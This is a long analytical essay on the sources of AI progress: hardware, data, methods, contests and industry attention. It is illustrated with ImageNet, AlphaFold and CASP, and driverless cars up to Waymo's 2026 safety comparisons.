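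A GPU performs many simple calculations at once. Chipmakers developed GPUs for graphics and video games, and researchers began to train neural networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with four GPUs and two CPU cores. Hooker attributes this reduction in hardware both to the GPUs and to clever ways of dividing the work between them.

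Several groups had built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s. Without a consumer market, these chips cost too much to keep improving, and the next generation of ordinary processors could quickly catch up with them. Chess was an exception, Hooker notes, because the prestige of beating a champion attracted corporate sponsors. IBM paid for Deep Blue's 480 chess chips, but neural network researchers didn't have a suitable chip until sales to gamers had paid for one.

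The hardware lottery helps explain why fields advanced at different times even though chips became faster for all of them. GPUs greatly sped up neural networks but did much less for programs with long chains of dependent steps. Image recognition could therefore gain cheap compute suddenly while other fields saw only the usual gradual improvement.

Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Ordinary processors also became about 1,000 times faster between 1980 and 2010. At that rate, a training run that took a week in 2010 would have taken more than two years in 1989. Networks like AlexNet would probably have become practical on ordinary processors eventually, but GPUs made them practical sooner.

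GPUs and ImageNet arrived within a few years of each other, so timing alone cannot show which of them had limited progress. Souza, Geuna and Rodriguez (2024) argue that open labelled datasets became important once computing power was no longer the main limit. That fits the events of 2012. AlexNet's rivals had ImageNet's pictures but still had error rates above 26%. Earlier convolutional networks had a good basic design but no comparable set of pictures to learn from.

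### How much less compute later networks needed

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured progress after AlexNet by holding skill fixed. They trained well-known later networks and counted the operations each needed to match their version of AlexNet, which had the right answer among its five guesses for 79.1% of pictures. The most efficient network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, under which chips double in capacity every two years, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient.

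Most of the reduction in calculation came from needing fewer passes through the training pictures. The 2019 network, EfficientNet, needed 22 times fewer passes and half as much calculation per pass. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes, but each took more than twice as much calculation, so its total reduction was 4.3-fold.

The factor of 44 depends on some details of the experiment. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the factor would have been 30 if its makers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the learning rate fell when training the later networks, which often improved their measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

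A larger omission is AlexNet itself, because the measurement starts after that jump, the largest of all. Nobody knows how much compute the hand-designed programs of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, or whether they could have matched it at all. Hernandez and Brown suggest that such first achievements might represent a 100-fold gain or more, but they base this on analogy, not measurement.

The fixed target also hides progress that depends on using more compute. VGG-11, a version of the network that came second in 2014, reached a higher final accuracy than AlexNet. But it needed more compute to reach any level of accuracy that AlexNet could reach, so it was a step backwards by Hernandez and Brown's measure.

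### Dividing the gains between compute, data and methods

Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a formula to the published results of about a hundred networks:

- accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
- C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)
- D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (years since 2012) + 0.063 × ln(pictures)

Accuracy here is how often the first guess is right. Compute and the number of training pictures are given as multiples of what AlexNet used. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either compute or pictures limits accuracy, however much there is of the other. The year in C stands in for methods that get more from the same compute, and the year in D stands in for methods that get more from the same pictures.

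For AlexNet, all the variable terms are zero, so the predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%. The real figure was about 63%. The formula gives these results for changes to that starting point:

| Change from AlexNet | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many pictures | 61.9% |
| Ten times the compute | 66.4% |
| Methods from three years later | 68.8% |
| Ten times the compute and the later methods | 73.2% |

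The last row is 12.5 points above AlexNet. Better methods account for about 8 of these points when added before the extra compute, and just under 7 when added after it. Averaging the two orders attributes about 60% of the gain to methods and about 40% to compute.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of averaging to compare real pairs of networks. They attribute 65% of the gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a network of the type that won in 2015, to better methods and 35% to more compute. Both networks trained on the same pictures, so none of the gain came from more data. The pair spans almost exactly the years in which AI crossed the human range.

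Compute and data matter more in comparisons that include later networks. Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of the progress over the whole period to compute, 45% to methods and 10% to data. It also reports that over 75% of the progress in methods was compute-augmenting, meaning it let researchers get more from the same compute. Making fewer passes through the same pictures also counts as compute-augmenting, because it uses less compute but the same number of different pictures.

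The formula also implies that better methods doubled effective compute every ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation on random resamples of their data and got an average of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months is well within that interval.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that the 16-month figure is higher because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, but their results do not support this well. They estimate a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy, close to AlexNet's level, and less than one month for a target of 88%. The choice of target greatly affects the estimate near the top of the range, but it doesn't explain why the two methods disagree at AlexNet's level.

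A more serious weakness is that the formula cannot show whether methods improved unusually fast during the crossing, between 2012 and 2015. It assumes that methods improved at a constant rate, and most of the networks in the data come from later years.

### How far data was the limit

Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, gave the data explanation its best-known slogan with their 2009 paper *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued that problems such as understanding language have no neat formulas, and that programs should learn from the large amounts of unlabelled, noisy data people produce anyway. That describes text on the web better than ImageNet, whose makers paid people to check every label. TinyImages, a 2008 collection of 80 million small pictures from web searches, was closer to the slogan. Nobody had verified its pictures, and many of the labels were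 wrong. The breakthrough in image recognition came with ImageNet, which was much smaller and cleaner.

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, another Google team, pointed out that GPU power and network size had grown every year since 2012 while the largest training set had stayed about the same size. To test what a far larger collection would add, they trained a network for two months on 50 GPUs, using 300 million pictures that Google had labelled automatically, with about 20% of the labels wrong. They then trained it further on ImageNet and compared it with a network trained only on ImageNet.

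Training on about 230 times as many pictures raised accuracy on the first guess from 77.5% to 79.2%. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula would have predicted a gain of about 3 percentage points, rather than the actual 1.7. The larger collection helped more when the network had to find and outline objects in a picture, and on one such test the score rose from 76.3 to 81.4.

Sun and colleagues also trained on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each equal gain took several times as many. The survey *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports the same pattern for Instagram pictures. Larger networks gained more from the extra pictures than smaller ones, which suggests compute limited how much the data could help. The results may understate the value of data, because Sun and colleagues had time for less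 than half of the planned training and used settings learned from smaller collections.

Larger collections may also be of higher quality. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) compared the 300 million pictures with a successor of nearly 3 billion. The larger set produced a better network even before either network had seen 300 million pictures, when the smaller set had not yet run out of new examples. The larger set may have had more varied pictures or better labels.

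Data mattered more where there was less of it. In 2013 the ImageNet contest added a harder task, finding every object in a picture, and the organisers greatly enlarged its training set the following year. The University of Amsterdam's results allow a rare comparison, since the team ran its old method on the new data:

| Method | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2013 | 22.6 |
| 2013 | 2014 | 26.3 |
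| 2014 | 2014 | 32.0 |
| 2014 | 2014, plus pictures from the main contest | 35.4 |

The Amsterdam team gained 7.1 points from two additions of data and 5.7 from its new method. Russakovsky and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the year's progress came mainly from algorithms. That conclusion is more plausible for the winning entries, which improved by 21.3 points, than for the Amsterdam team.

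The broadest argument for the importance of data is still the Edge essay, in which Alexander Wissner-Gross looked at six breakthroughs and found that they came much sooner after their datasets than after their algorithms.

| Breakthrough | Years after the algorithm | Years after the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
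| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

Wissner-Gross chose the "most publicized" advances of thirty years, so the list cannot show how often a new dataset leads to a breakthrough. This probably happens rarely, since Google's dataset search engine lists some 25 million datasets, according to *competition makes big datasets winners* (2022), and few come into wide use.

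The essay also dates each algorithm from its earliest precursor but often dates the data from its latest edition. Watson's lag is one year because its makers had updated their copy of Wikipedia and other sources the year before, although Wikipedia itself was about ten years old. GoogLeNet's algorithm was 25 years old only if AlexNet's improvements don't count. Counting them makes the algorithm two years old, when the dataset was four. The table also has no column for hardware, so readers can't tell from it whether a delay was due to a lack of data or a lack of GPUs.

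Still, the ImageNet case supports a narrower version of the claim. A large, clean collection was probably necessary for the jump in 2012, but the collection then stayed the same size while the error fell from 16.4% to 3.6%, so more data cannot explain that fall. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* applies Wissner-Gross's argument to language models, where web text changed the amount of available data far more.

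### What the contest added

*Introduction to Computer Vision* argues that a big labelled dataset doesn't drive progress without a shared competition. But the competition also needed a big dataset. PASCAL VOC had run a similar contest every year since 2005, but the turning point came in the ImageNet contest, which had more than 60 times as many pictures.

The contest's clearest effect was that other groups quickly copied the winner. AlexNet beat the second-placed team by almost ten percentage points on the same pictures and the same hidden test, so easier data could not explain the result. The next year, most teams entered convolutional networks, and 9 of the 18 teams in the main task beat AlexNet's result. The University of Oxford's group came third in 2012 with hand-designed features and an error of 27.0%. Its error fell to 15.2% in 2013 and 7.3% in 2014, when it used networks with up to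 19 layers.

Interest in the contest grew most after the initial jump in accuracy. The contest drew 21 teams in its first three years combined, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. Hernandez and Brown report that investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Three people at a university made the initial jump, so the surge of interest cannot have caused it. The surge probably did help with later gains, since Google won in 2014 and Microsoft in 2015.

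The error rate fell by more than 20 percentage points, and only a small part of that can be explained by luck or memorised pictures. Both could help entrants do well on the test without getting better at the task, which is what critics of contests object to. The organisers used the same test pictures from 2012 to 2014, and 36 teams sent in 123 entries in 2014, so some could have ranked high by luck. But with 100,000 test pictures, luck would put the best of 123 equally good entries only about 0.2 points ahead of the average. Sun and colleagues found that 890 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, which entrants use to check their programs, had near-copies in the training set. Even if networks got all of these right only by memory, that would raise their accuracy by at most 1.8 points.

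The gains also carried over to other tasks. Sun and colleagues cite a study finding that networks with better ImageNet scores were better at finding objects in other image collections. That would be unlikely if the contest had mainly rewarded fitting its own test.

A single score can still misrepresent skill. For each category, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result of any entry from 2012 to 2014. These results averaged 94.6% accuracy, close to the trained human's 94.9%. Accuracy was perfect in 121 categories but only 59% in the hardest. The difficult categories included hooks, water bottles and restaurants, which people recognise easily. Dog breeds, which most people cannot tell apart, made up 120 of the 1,000 categories.

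Contests also direct effort towards whatever they measure. ImageNet ranked entries without regard to cost, which encouraged entrants to use more compute. DAWNBench, a later contest, ranked entries by the cost of training a network to a fixed accuracy on the same pictures. Its entrants cut that cost from $2,323 to $12.60 through better methods, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the chips.

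## Protein structure: public data and the arrival of an industrial team

Biologists who predict protein shapes had a public archive of examples and a regular blind contest well before ImageNet existed, but their scores barely improved for about ten years. Scores began to rise in the mid-2010s, then jumped after DeepMind entered the contest in 2018. Academic groups were working on the same problem with the same public data, so this case shows better than most what a well-funded team adds to a field.

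### The task and the contest

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape affects what the protein does, but measuring it in a laboratory takes months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that about 100,000 structures had been measured, compared with billions of known amino acid sequences. The task is to predict the shape from the sequence. People cannot do this unaided, so there is no human range to cross, and the natural standard is the accuracy of a laboratory measurement.

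CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested programs every two years since 1994. The organisers choose proteins whose structures laboratories have just measured but not yet released, and give entrants only the sequences. To calculate the main score, GDT_TS, assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and average the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.

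Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who entered CASP, gives a rough guide to the scale in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score around 20, predictions with a roughly correct overall shape score about 50, and only predictions that also get the small details right score above 90.

### What academic groups had already built

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of measured protein structures. Databases of protein sequences grew much faster because reading genes became cheap while measuring structures remained expensive. These sequences are useful because related proteins in different species usually have similar structures.

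*AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021) explains how programs infer a protein's shape from the sequences of related proteins. A positively charged amino acid may hold a protein together by touching a negatively charged one. If a mutation reverses the first charge, the protein may no longer fold unless the second charge reverses too. Two positions that tend to change together across many related proteins are therefore probably close to each other in the folded protein, even if far apart along the chain. Programs look for such pairs in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one related protein in each row and one position in each column.

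Researchers tried this in the 1990s with little success, because their statistics were too simple. Better statistics made it work from about 2011. In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group showed that a deep residual network, the type that had won the ImageNet contest a year earlier, could turn the raw correlations into much better predictions of which amino acids touch.

Some programs that used these correlations scored better in the 2018 contest than in 2016, even though they had not changed. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi suggests that growing sequence databases were responsible, although the difficulty of the proteins also varies from one contest to the next.

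### The jumps of 2018 and 2020

DeepMind first entered the CASP contest in 2018, at CASP13, and its program AlphaFold won the category for proteins with no known related structure to use as a template. AlQuraishi compared the result with the average gain between contests from 2012 to 2016. AlphaFold improved by about 1.8 times that average, while the second-placed entry, from Yang Zhang's group, improved by about the average amount.

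That comparison makes the jump look more unusual than it was. Most of the progress between 2012 and 2016 came in the last two years, so the average for the whole period is much lower than the gain from 2014 to 2016. By AlQuraishi's own account, academic groups gained about as many points in those two years as DeepMind did in 2018, but they got few headlines. AlphaFold's lead also depended on the measure. CASP ranks groups by z-scores, which show how far a prediction lies above the average entry, and *Before and after AlphaFold2* gives AlphaFold a total of 52.8, against 36.6 for the runner-up. But over all the proteins, including those with known relatives, Zhang's group had a slightly higher average GDT score.

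The CASP14 result in 2020 does not depend on such choices. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 and made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had been best for about a third of its targets. Half of AlphaFold 2's predictions had a typical backbone error below 0.96 ångströms, ignoring the worst-placed 5% of each chain, compared with a median of 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

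In 2018 AlQuraishi expected scores above 90 for most proteins to come only in the late 2020s. He also expected a median error of about 4 ångströms by 2022, and the second-best group of 2020 was roughly on course for that. The rest of the field is therefore a rough control group. It improved at about the rate that AlQuraishi, an informed participant, had predicted, while DeepMind was years ahead of his forecast.

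### What DeepMind added

The first AlphaFold was close to what academic groups were doing. Earlier programs predicted only whether two amino acids touched. AlphaFold predicted how likely each possible distance between them was, and turned these probabilities into an energy:

energy = −Σ log(p(d) / p_ref(d))

The sum runs over all pairs of amino acids. Here p(d) is the network's probability that a pair lies a distance d apart, and p_ref(d) is the probability of that distance in proteins generally. Likely distances give a low energy, so the program adjusted the chain step by step to minimize this energy combined with a more traditional physical one. DeepMind had been assembling structures from fragments, as others did, until it discovered halfway through the contest that this simple search was enough.

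AlphaFold 2 was a new design, which works as follows:

1. The program searches the databases for related sequences and for measured structures that might be similar.
2. A network called the Evoformer keeps two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one for pairs of amino acids. In each of its 48 blocks, both tables update each other. If the sequences suggest that A is near B, the pair table may suggest that C is near D, and the network can look for support for that in the sequences.
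3. The pair table is also updated in triangles, because the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C.
4. A structure module treats each amino acid as a separate floating piece and moves and rotates all the pieces into place.
5. The result goes back to the start, and the whole process repeats three more times.

Training adjusts every stage to reduce the error in the final shape, whereas the first AlphaFold's network was trained only to predict distances. DeepMind then used the trained program to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept those with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new copy on these and real measurements. This improved accuracy considerably, although training on real measurements alone already worked well.

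Ablations by Jumper and colleagues showed that many parts of AlphaFold 2 contributed to its accuracy. *Starting at Go* summarises the effects as largely additive, but at least two of the parts overlap. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi points out that the program hardly gets worse without its method of comparing positions in three dimensions, as long as it can still feed its results back to the start. AlphaFold 2's lead came from many ideas that worked well together rather than from a single insight, and this kind of progress favours a team able to try a lot of ideas.

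### Why the academic groups were overtaken

AlQuraishi counted dozens of academic groups, with researchers probably in the low hundreds, against about ten researchers at DeepMind, so headcount does not explain the result. He attributed roughly half of AlphaFold's 2018 improvement to simple ideas and half to the engineering of the network that predicted distances.

AlQuraishi puts much of the blame on secrecy in his first essay. Groups withheld their discoveries until each contest ended, so the field pooled its knowledge only every two years. In 2018 Xu's group predicted distances but used a simple method to build the shape from them. Zhang's group built the shape with a sophisticated method but still relied on the older predictions of which amino acids touch. AlQuraishi thinks combining Xu's dist
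predictions with Zhang's building method might have rivalled AlphaFold. University laboratories also had few professional software engineers, and drug companies, which had more to gain than Google, had invested almost nothing in the problem.

The second essay puts the talent of the particular people first and organisation second. DeepMind's researchers stayed in the same job for years and worked towards one goal, and 18 of them shared first authorship. Students and junior researchers at universities move on after a few years and need results of their own. These are the impressions of a competitor whose own program had done poorly in 2018, and no comparison isolates the effect of any one factor. The secrecy explanation fits 2018 better than 2020, when no two academic programs combined would have matched AlphaFold 2.

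The contrast between industry and universities was also less sharp than it looked. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans and colleagues), DeepMind's account of the first AlphaFold, was co-written by David Jones, an academic who had helped develop the new statistics for finding correlated positions.

Some researchers at the 2018 meeting credited the victory to the resources of DeepMind's parent company. AlQuraishi rejected that view for AlphaFold 2, writing that its many new ideas "have nothing to do with compute power". He had first guessed that universities would have needed ten years to get as far, while a friend had guessed two. After reading the full method, he settled on at least five or six. DeepMind clearly sped up progress, but well-informed estimates vary too widely to establish by how many years.

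### How quickly others caught up

Money was probably not the main obstacle, because many groups could reproduce the first AlphaFold's results right after DeepMind explained the system in two detailed talks in 2018. David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which came second in 2020, built a very similar system called trRosetta.

DeepMind revealed much less about AlphaFold 2 at the 2020 meeting, but its outline of the main ideas was still useful. Baker's group released RoseTTAFold in mid-2021, shortly before DeepMind published its full method. According to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*, RoseTTAFold processes the sequences, the pairs of amino acids and the three-dimensional shape on three connected tracks. It came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not match it.

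In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of AlphaFold 2 from scratch. On nearly 200 recently measured structures, the copy scored 0.911 and the original 0.913 on lDDT, a scale from 0 to 1 that compares distances between nearby atoms. AlQuraishi led this work, so he is less of an outside observer of the field than his essays might suggest.

Training OpenFold took about 50,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $130,000 at the hourly price implied by the bill for the Stratego program Ataraxos. OpenFold reached 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, or about $4,000. DeepMind's original was trained on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days. A full training run is expensive for one university group, though a drug company could easily afford it.

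Unlike DeepMind, the copy's builders had the published design and used AlphaFold 2's predictions as extra training examples. The training figure also leaves out the preparation of the alignments, which took millions of processor hours. Still, the evidence suggests that the design was the scarce input, and that finding it was much harder than paying for the final training run. Money mattered mainly because it paid for a skilled team and the experiments that team discarded. DeepMind has not published a full account of those experiments, so outsiders cannot say how much the search cost.

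### How much data was needed

Ahdritz and colleagues also retrained OpenFold on small parts of the Protein Data Bank. Some of these training sets were random samples, while others left out most known types of fold to test whether the program could predict shapes unlike any in its training data.

| Training set | Number of structures | Accuracy (lDDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | about 132,000 | 0.83 |
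| Random sample | 10,000 | over 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 5% of fold types | 2,000 | nearly 0.6 |
| First AlphaFold, at CASP13 | over 100,000 | 0.62 |

With less than 8% of the structures, the new design almost equalled its early result on the full set. The archive had held 10,000 structures long before 2018, so a shortage of measured structures probably did not delay progress. An archive of that size from an earlier decade would have been less varied than a random sample of the modern one, but a test with few fold types suggests that the program can learn from less varied data. Programs trained almost entirely on proteins made of either spirals or flat sheets scored over 0.7 on proteins containing both.

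The comparison with the first AlphaFold makes OpenFold look better than it should. The bottom row comes from CASP, while the random samples were tested on structures from CAMEO, a continuous public test whose proteins AlQuraishi himself had described as often too easy. The fold-type test used a third set of proteins. Models trained only briefly also fail to learn some rare features, and DeepMind had the whole archive while it worked out the design.

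The experiment reduced the number of structures but not the number of sequences, since each of the 1,000 training proteins still came with an alignment from the full databases. Jumper and colleagues tested the sequences separately by removing two large collections drawn partly from soil and seawater. Removing one lowered the average GDT score by 0.4 points and removing the other lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1, so either collection could mostly replace the other. The losses were concentrated in a few proteins with hardly any relatives left in the databases, because accuracy drops sharply below about 30 related sequences and improves little above 100. Growth in sequence data was therefore important for some proteins, while many others already had enough.

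### A regression with five points

Thompson and colleagues included protein structure in the study that also covered chess and Go. They reviewed about 200 papers from CASP but found usable compute figures for only five cases, including both of DeepMind's programs. A line fitted to these five cases rises 6.7 GDT points for every tenfold increase in compute and explains 87% of the variance.

The slope has a standard error of 1.47. With so few data points, that gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 11 points. One of the five compute figures is a guess, since Thompson and colleagues assumed that the first AlphaFold used four times as much compute as an academic program called ProSPr.

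The main problem is that AlphaFold 2, which had the most compute, also had the newest method, the largest sequence databases and an unusually strong team. More data of the same kind would not solve this. Adding the year and a marker for DeepMind to the regression would mean estimating four numbers from five data points. As it stands, the fitted line attributes all of the improvement to compute and none to better methods, although the ablations show that methods mattered. Compute in the sample grew about 29,000-fold, which at 6.7 points per tenfold increase predicts a 30-point gain, more than the actual rise from about 65 to 92.

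OpenFold's training gives a better idea of what extra compute does when the method stays fixed. Going from 90% to 95% of the final accuracy took 1.7 times as much compute, and the last 5% took another 20-fold increase. Using the extra compute to train a larger network, rather than the same one for longer, might have gained more. But a steady gain over a 29,000-fold range of compute almost certainly comes partly from changes in method.

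### Did attention follow promise?

When DeepMind entered the field, scores had been rising since 2014, and Xu's group had shown in 2016 that deep networks worked. Jumper and colleagues themselves attribute the recent progress of prediction methods to the steady growth of the Protein Data Bank, the very fast growth of gene sequencing and the rapid development of deep learning. They also note that earlier networks borrowed from computer vision by treating the correlations between positions as a kind of image.

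According to AlQuraishi, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has said the company likes well-defined problems with clear objectives and measures. Protein structure prediction had both, along with plenty of data and a public ranking every two years. AlQuraishi adds that DeepMind likes to attract attention, and that by the late 2010s the problem had become almost entirely one of machine learning, the company's speciality.

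DeepMind was drawn to protein structure because the problem already looked promising. A company that picks such problems will be present at many fast advances that would have happened anyway, which makes its attention look more powerful than it is. In this case, though, DeepMind probably brought the solution forward by several years, even if it did not make the problem tractable. Other groups had the same data and two years to learn from the first AlphaFold, and they were still far behind in 2020.

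DeepMind's lead shrank once its method was public. It did not enter CASP15, in 2022. *OpenProteinSet* reports average scores of 73.8 for OpenFold and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2 on 90 protein domains from that contest. The difference is well within the margin of error. More companies have also taken up the problem since it became famous. Apple, for example, has released SimpleFold, which has a simpler design and does not use alignments.

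Some related problems remain unsolved despite the increased attention. Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, and *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports that current programs still handle them badly. A version of AlphaFold 2 retrained to find alternative shapes predicted 57% of them correctly, mostly those involving small or moderate changes, but it consistently failed on proteins that switch folds. One likely reason is that the archive seldom contains the same protein in both folds, so the programs have few examples to learn from.

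## Driverless cars: prizes and money without a fast crossing

Protein structure prediction had a regular contest, public data and eventually a rich company working on it, and programs then improved greatly within a few years. Driverless cars had all of these on a larger scale. Prizes attracted hundreds of teams, companies spent tens of billions of dollars, and test cars collected data on every trip. Yet robotaxis (driverless taxis) did not open to the public until thirteen years after cars first drove themselves through traffic in a contest, and in late 2026 they still serve only certain cities.

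### The DARPA challenges

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Defense Department, held three races for vehicles with no driver and no remote control. Most of the figures below come from its report to Congress, DARPA (2006), and its online account of the 2007 race. The 2007 prize amounts are from Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007).

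| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Teams that applied | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | about 60 miles of streets with traffic |
| Best result | about 7 miles | five vehicles finished | six vehicles finished |

In the 2004 race, one vehicle hit a fence, another backed away from some sagebrush, and several never moved. The best, from Carnegie Mellon, went about seven miles before taking a sharp bend too fast. Nineteen months later, Stanford's car Stanley won the next race in 6 hours and 53 minutes. The field as a whole had also improved, with the median of its 23 vehicles covering 26 miles.

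Faster chips cannot explain much of this progress, because they improve less than twofold in 19 months. Stanford's car, Stanley, was a standard Volkswagen with six ordinary processors, five laser range finders, a camera and radar. DARPA described the race as largely a contest of software, in which teams had to teach their vehicles to tell passable ground from impassable. Stanford's team of about 50 people formed in July 2004, tested a complete prototype that December and then drove it for hundreds of miles. Most of the ideas and machines were already available, and progress jumped once enough people worked on the problem, as the attention explanation predicts.

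The task was narrow, though. DARPA set the speeds, gave the teams the exact route two hours before the start and kept ordinary traffic away. The 2007 race was closer to real driving, because vehicles had to merge, park, take turns at junctions and share the streets with thirty cars with professional drivers. The winner, Carnegie Mellon's Boss, averaged 14 mph over about 55 miles, according to Electronic Design. Two vehicles bumped into each other at low speed, and officials stopped a third just before it entered a building.

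Even this success fell far short of ordinary human reliability. Five of the eleven finalists failed to finish. If all eleven had covered 55 miles, that would be about one failure every 120 miles. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, gives a rate of one reported crash per 526,000 miles for American drivers in 2013. That is more than 4,000 times as far, though the comparison is rough because a failure to finish is not a crash.

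### Investment and missed forecasts

Google began its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009 and hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. Other companies followed. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, counted about $80 billion of investment in self-driving technology between 2014 and 2017, including acquisitions.

Forecasts from this period were much too optimistic. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in 2015 that the team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16. That December Elon Musk predicted complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021. Congress had set a goal in 2000 that a third of the army's ground combat vehicles operate without a crew by 2015, and the army did not come close to meeting it.

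Waymo opened a driverless service in part of Phoenix in 2020, so the forecasts were less wrong about when the first service would open than about how fast such services would spread. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise in late 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Nobody has yet built a car that can drive itself in all the conditions people can drive in.

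### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its coverage area grew by nearly 250 square miles within a week in October (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, though its cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

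By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes over those miles with police records from the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made an independent comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reports the institute's crash rates per mile.

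| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury (Waymo's figures) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle (Waymo's figures) | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's figures) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS, 2021–2024) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The main difficulty is that people report only about half of all crashes, but companies had to report even minor scrapes until the rules changed in 2025. IIHS therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles.

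These judgements can differ. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the same kind of reports and counted about 27% as reportable. If Waymo's total rose in proportion, its advantage would shrink from 68% to about 61%. Waymo's injury comparison assumes that people do not report 32% of injury crashes. Without a correction for these unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

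Empty cars also make driverless crashes look less harmful, because nobody inside can get hurt. Jang found that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes cause injuries. It cannot explain Waymo's whole advantage, since airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by the same 82%. The age of the cars doesn't explain it either. In an insurance study cited by Waymo, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models over 25 million miles.

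The advantage varies with the kind of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. Other drivers' mistakes therefore make up a large part of the remaining risk.

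These results place Waymo above the average driver on the streets it serves, but they don't show that it is better than the best drivers. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, and nobody has comparable mileage data for careful professionals. Collision Repair Mag reports that the IIHS comparison left out motorways. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though it had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin.

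### Counting miles to prove a lower death rate

Deaths are so rare that even a very safe fleet needs an enormous distance to prove its safety. If a fleet's true death rate per mile is F, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that its rate is below the human one, this chance must be no more than 5% when F is the human rate. Solving for n gives the formula used by Kalra and Paddock:

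n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The US rate for 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the road safety agency NHTSA's release *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. F is therefore 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 272 million miles, almost exactly the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026.

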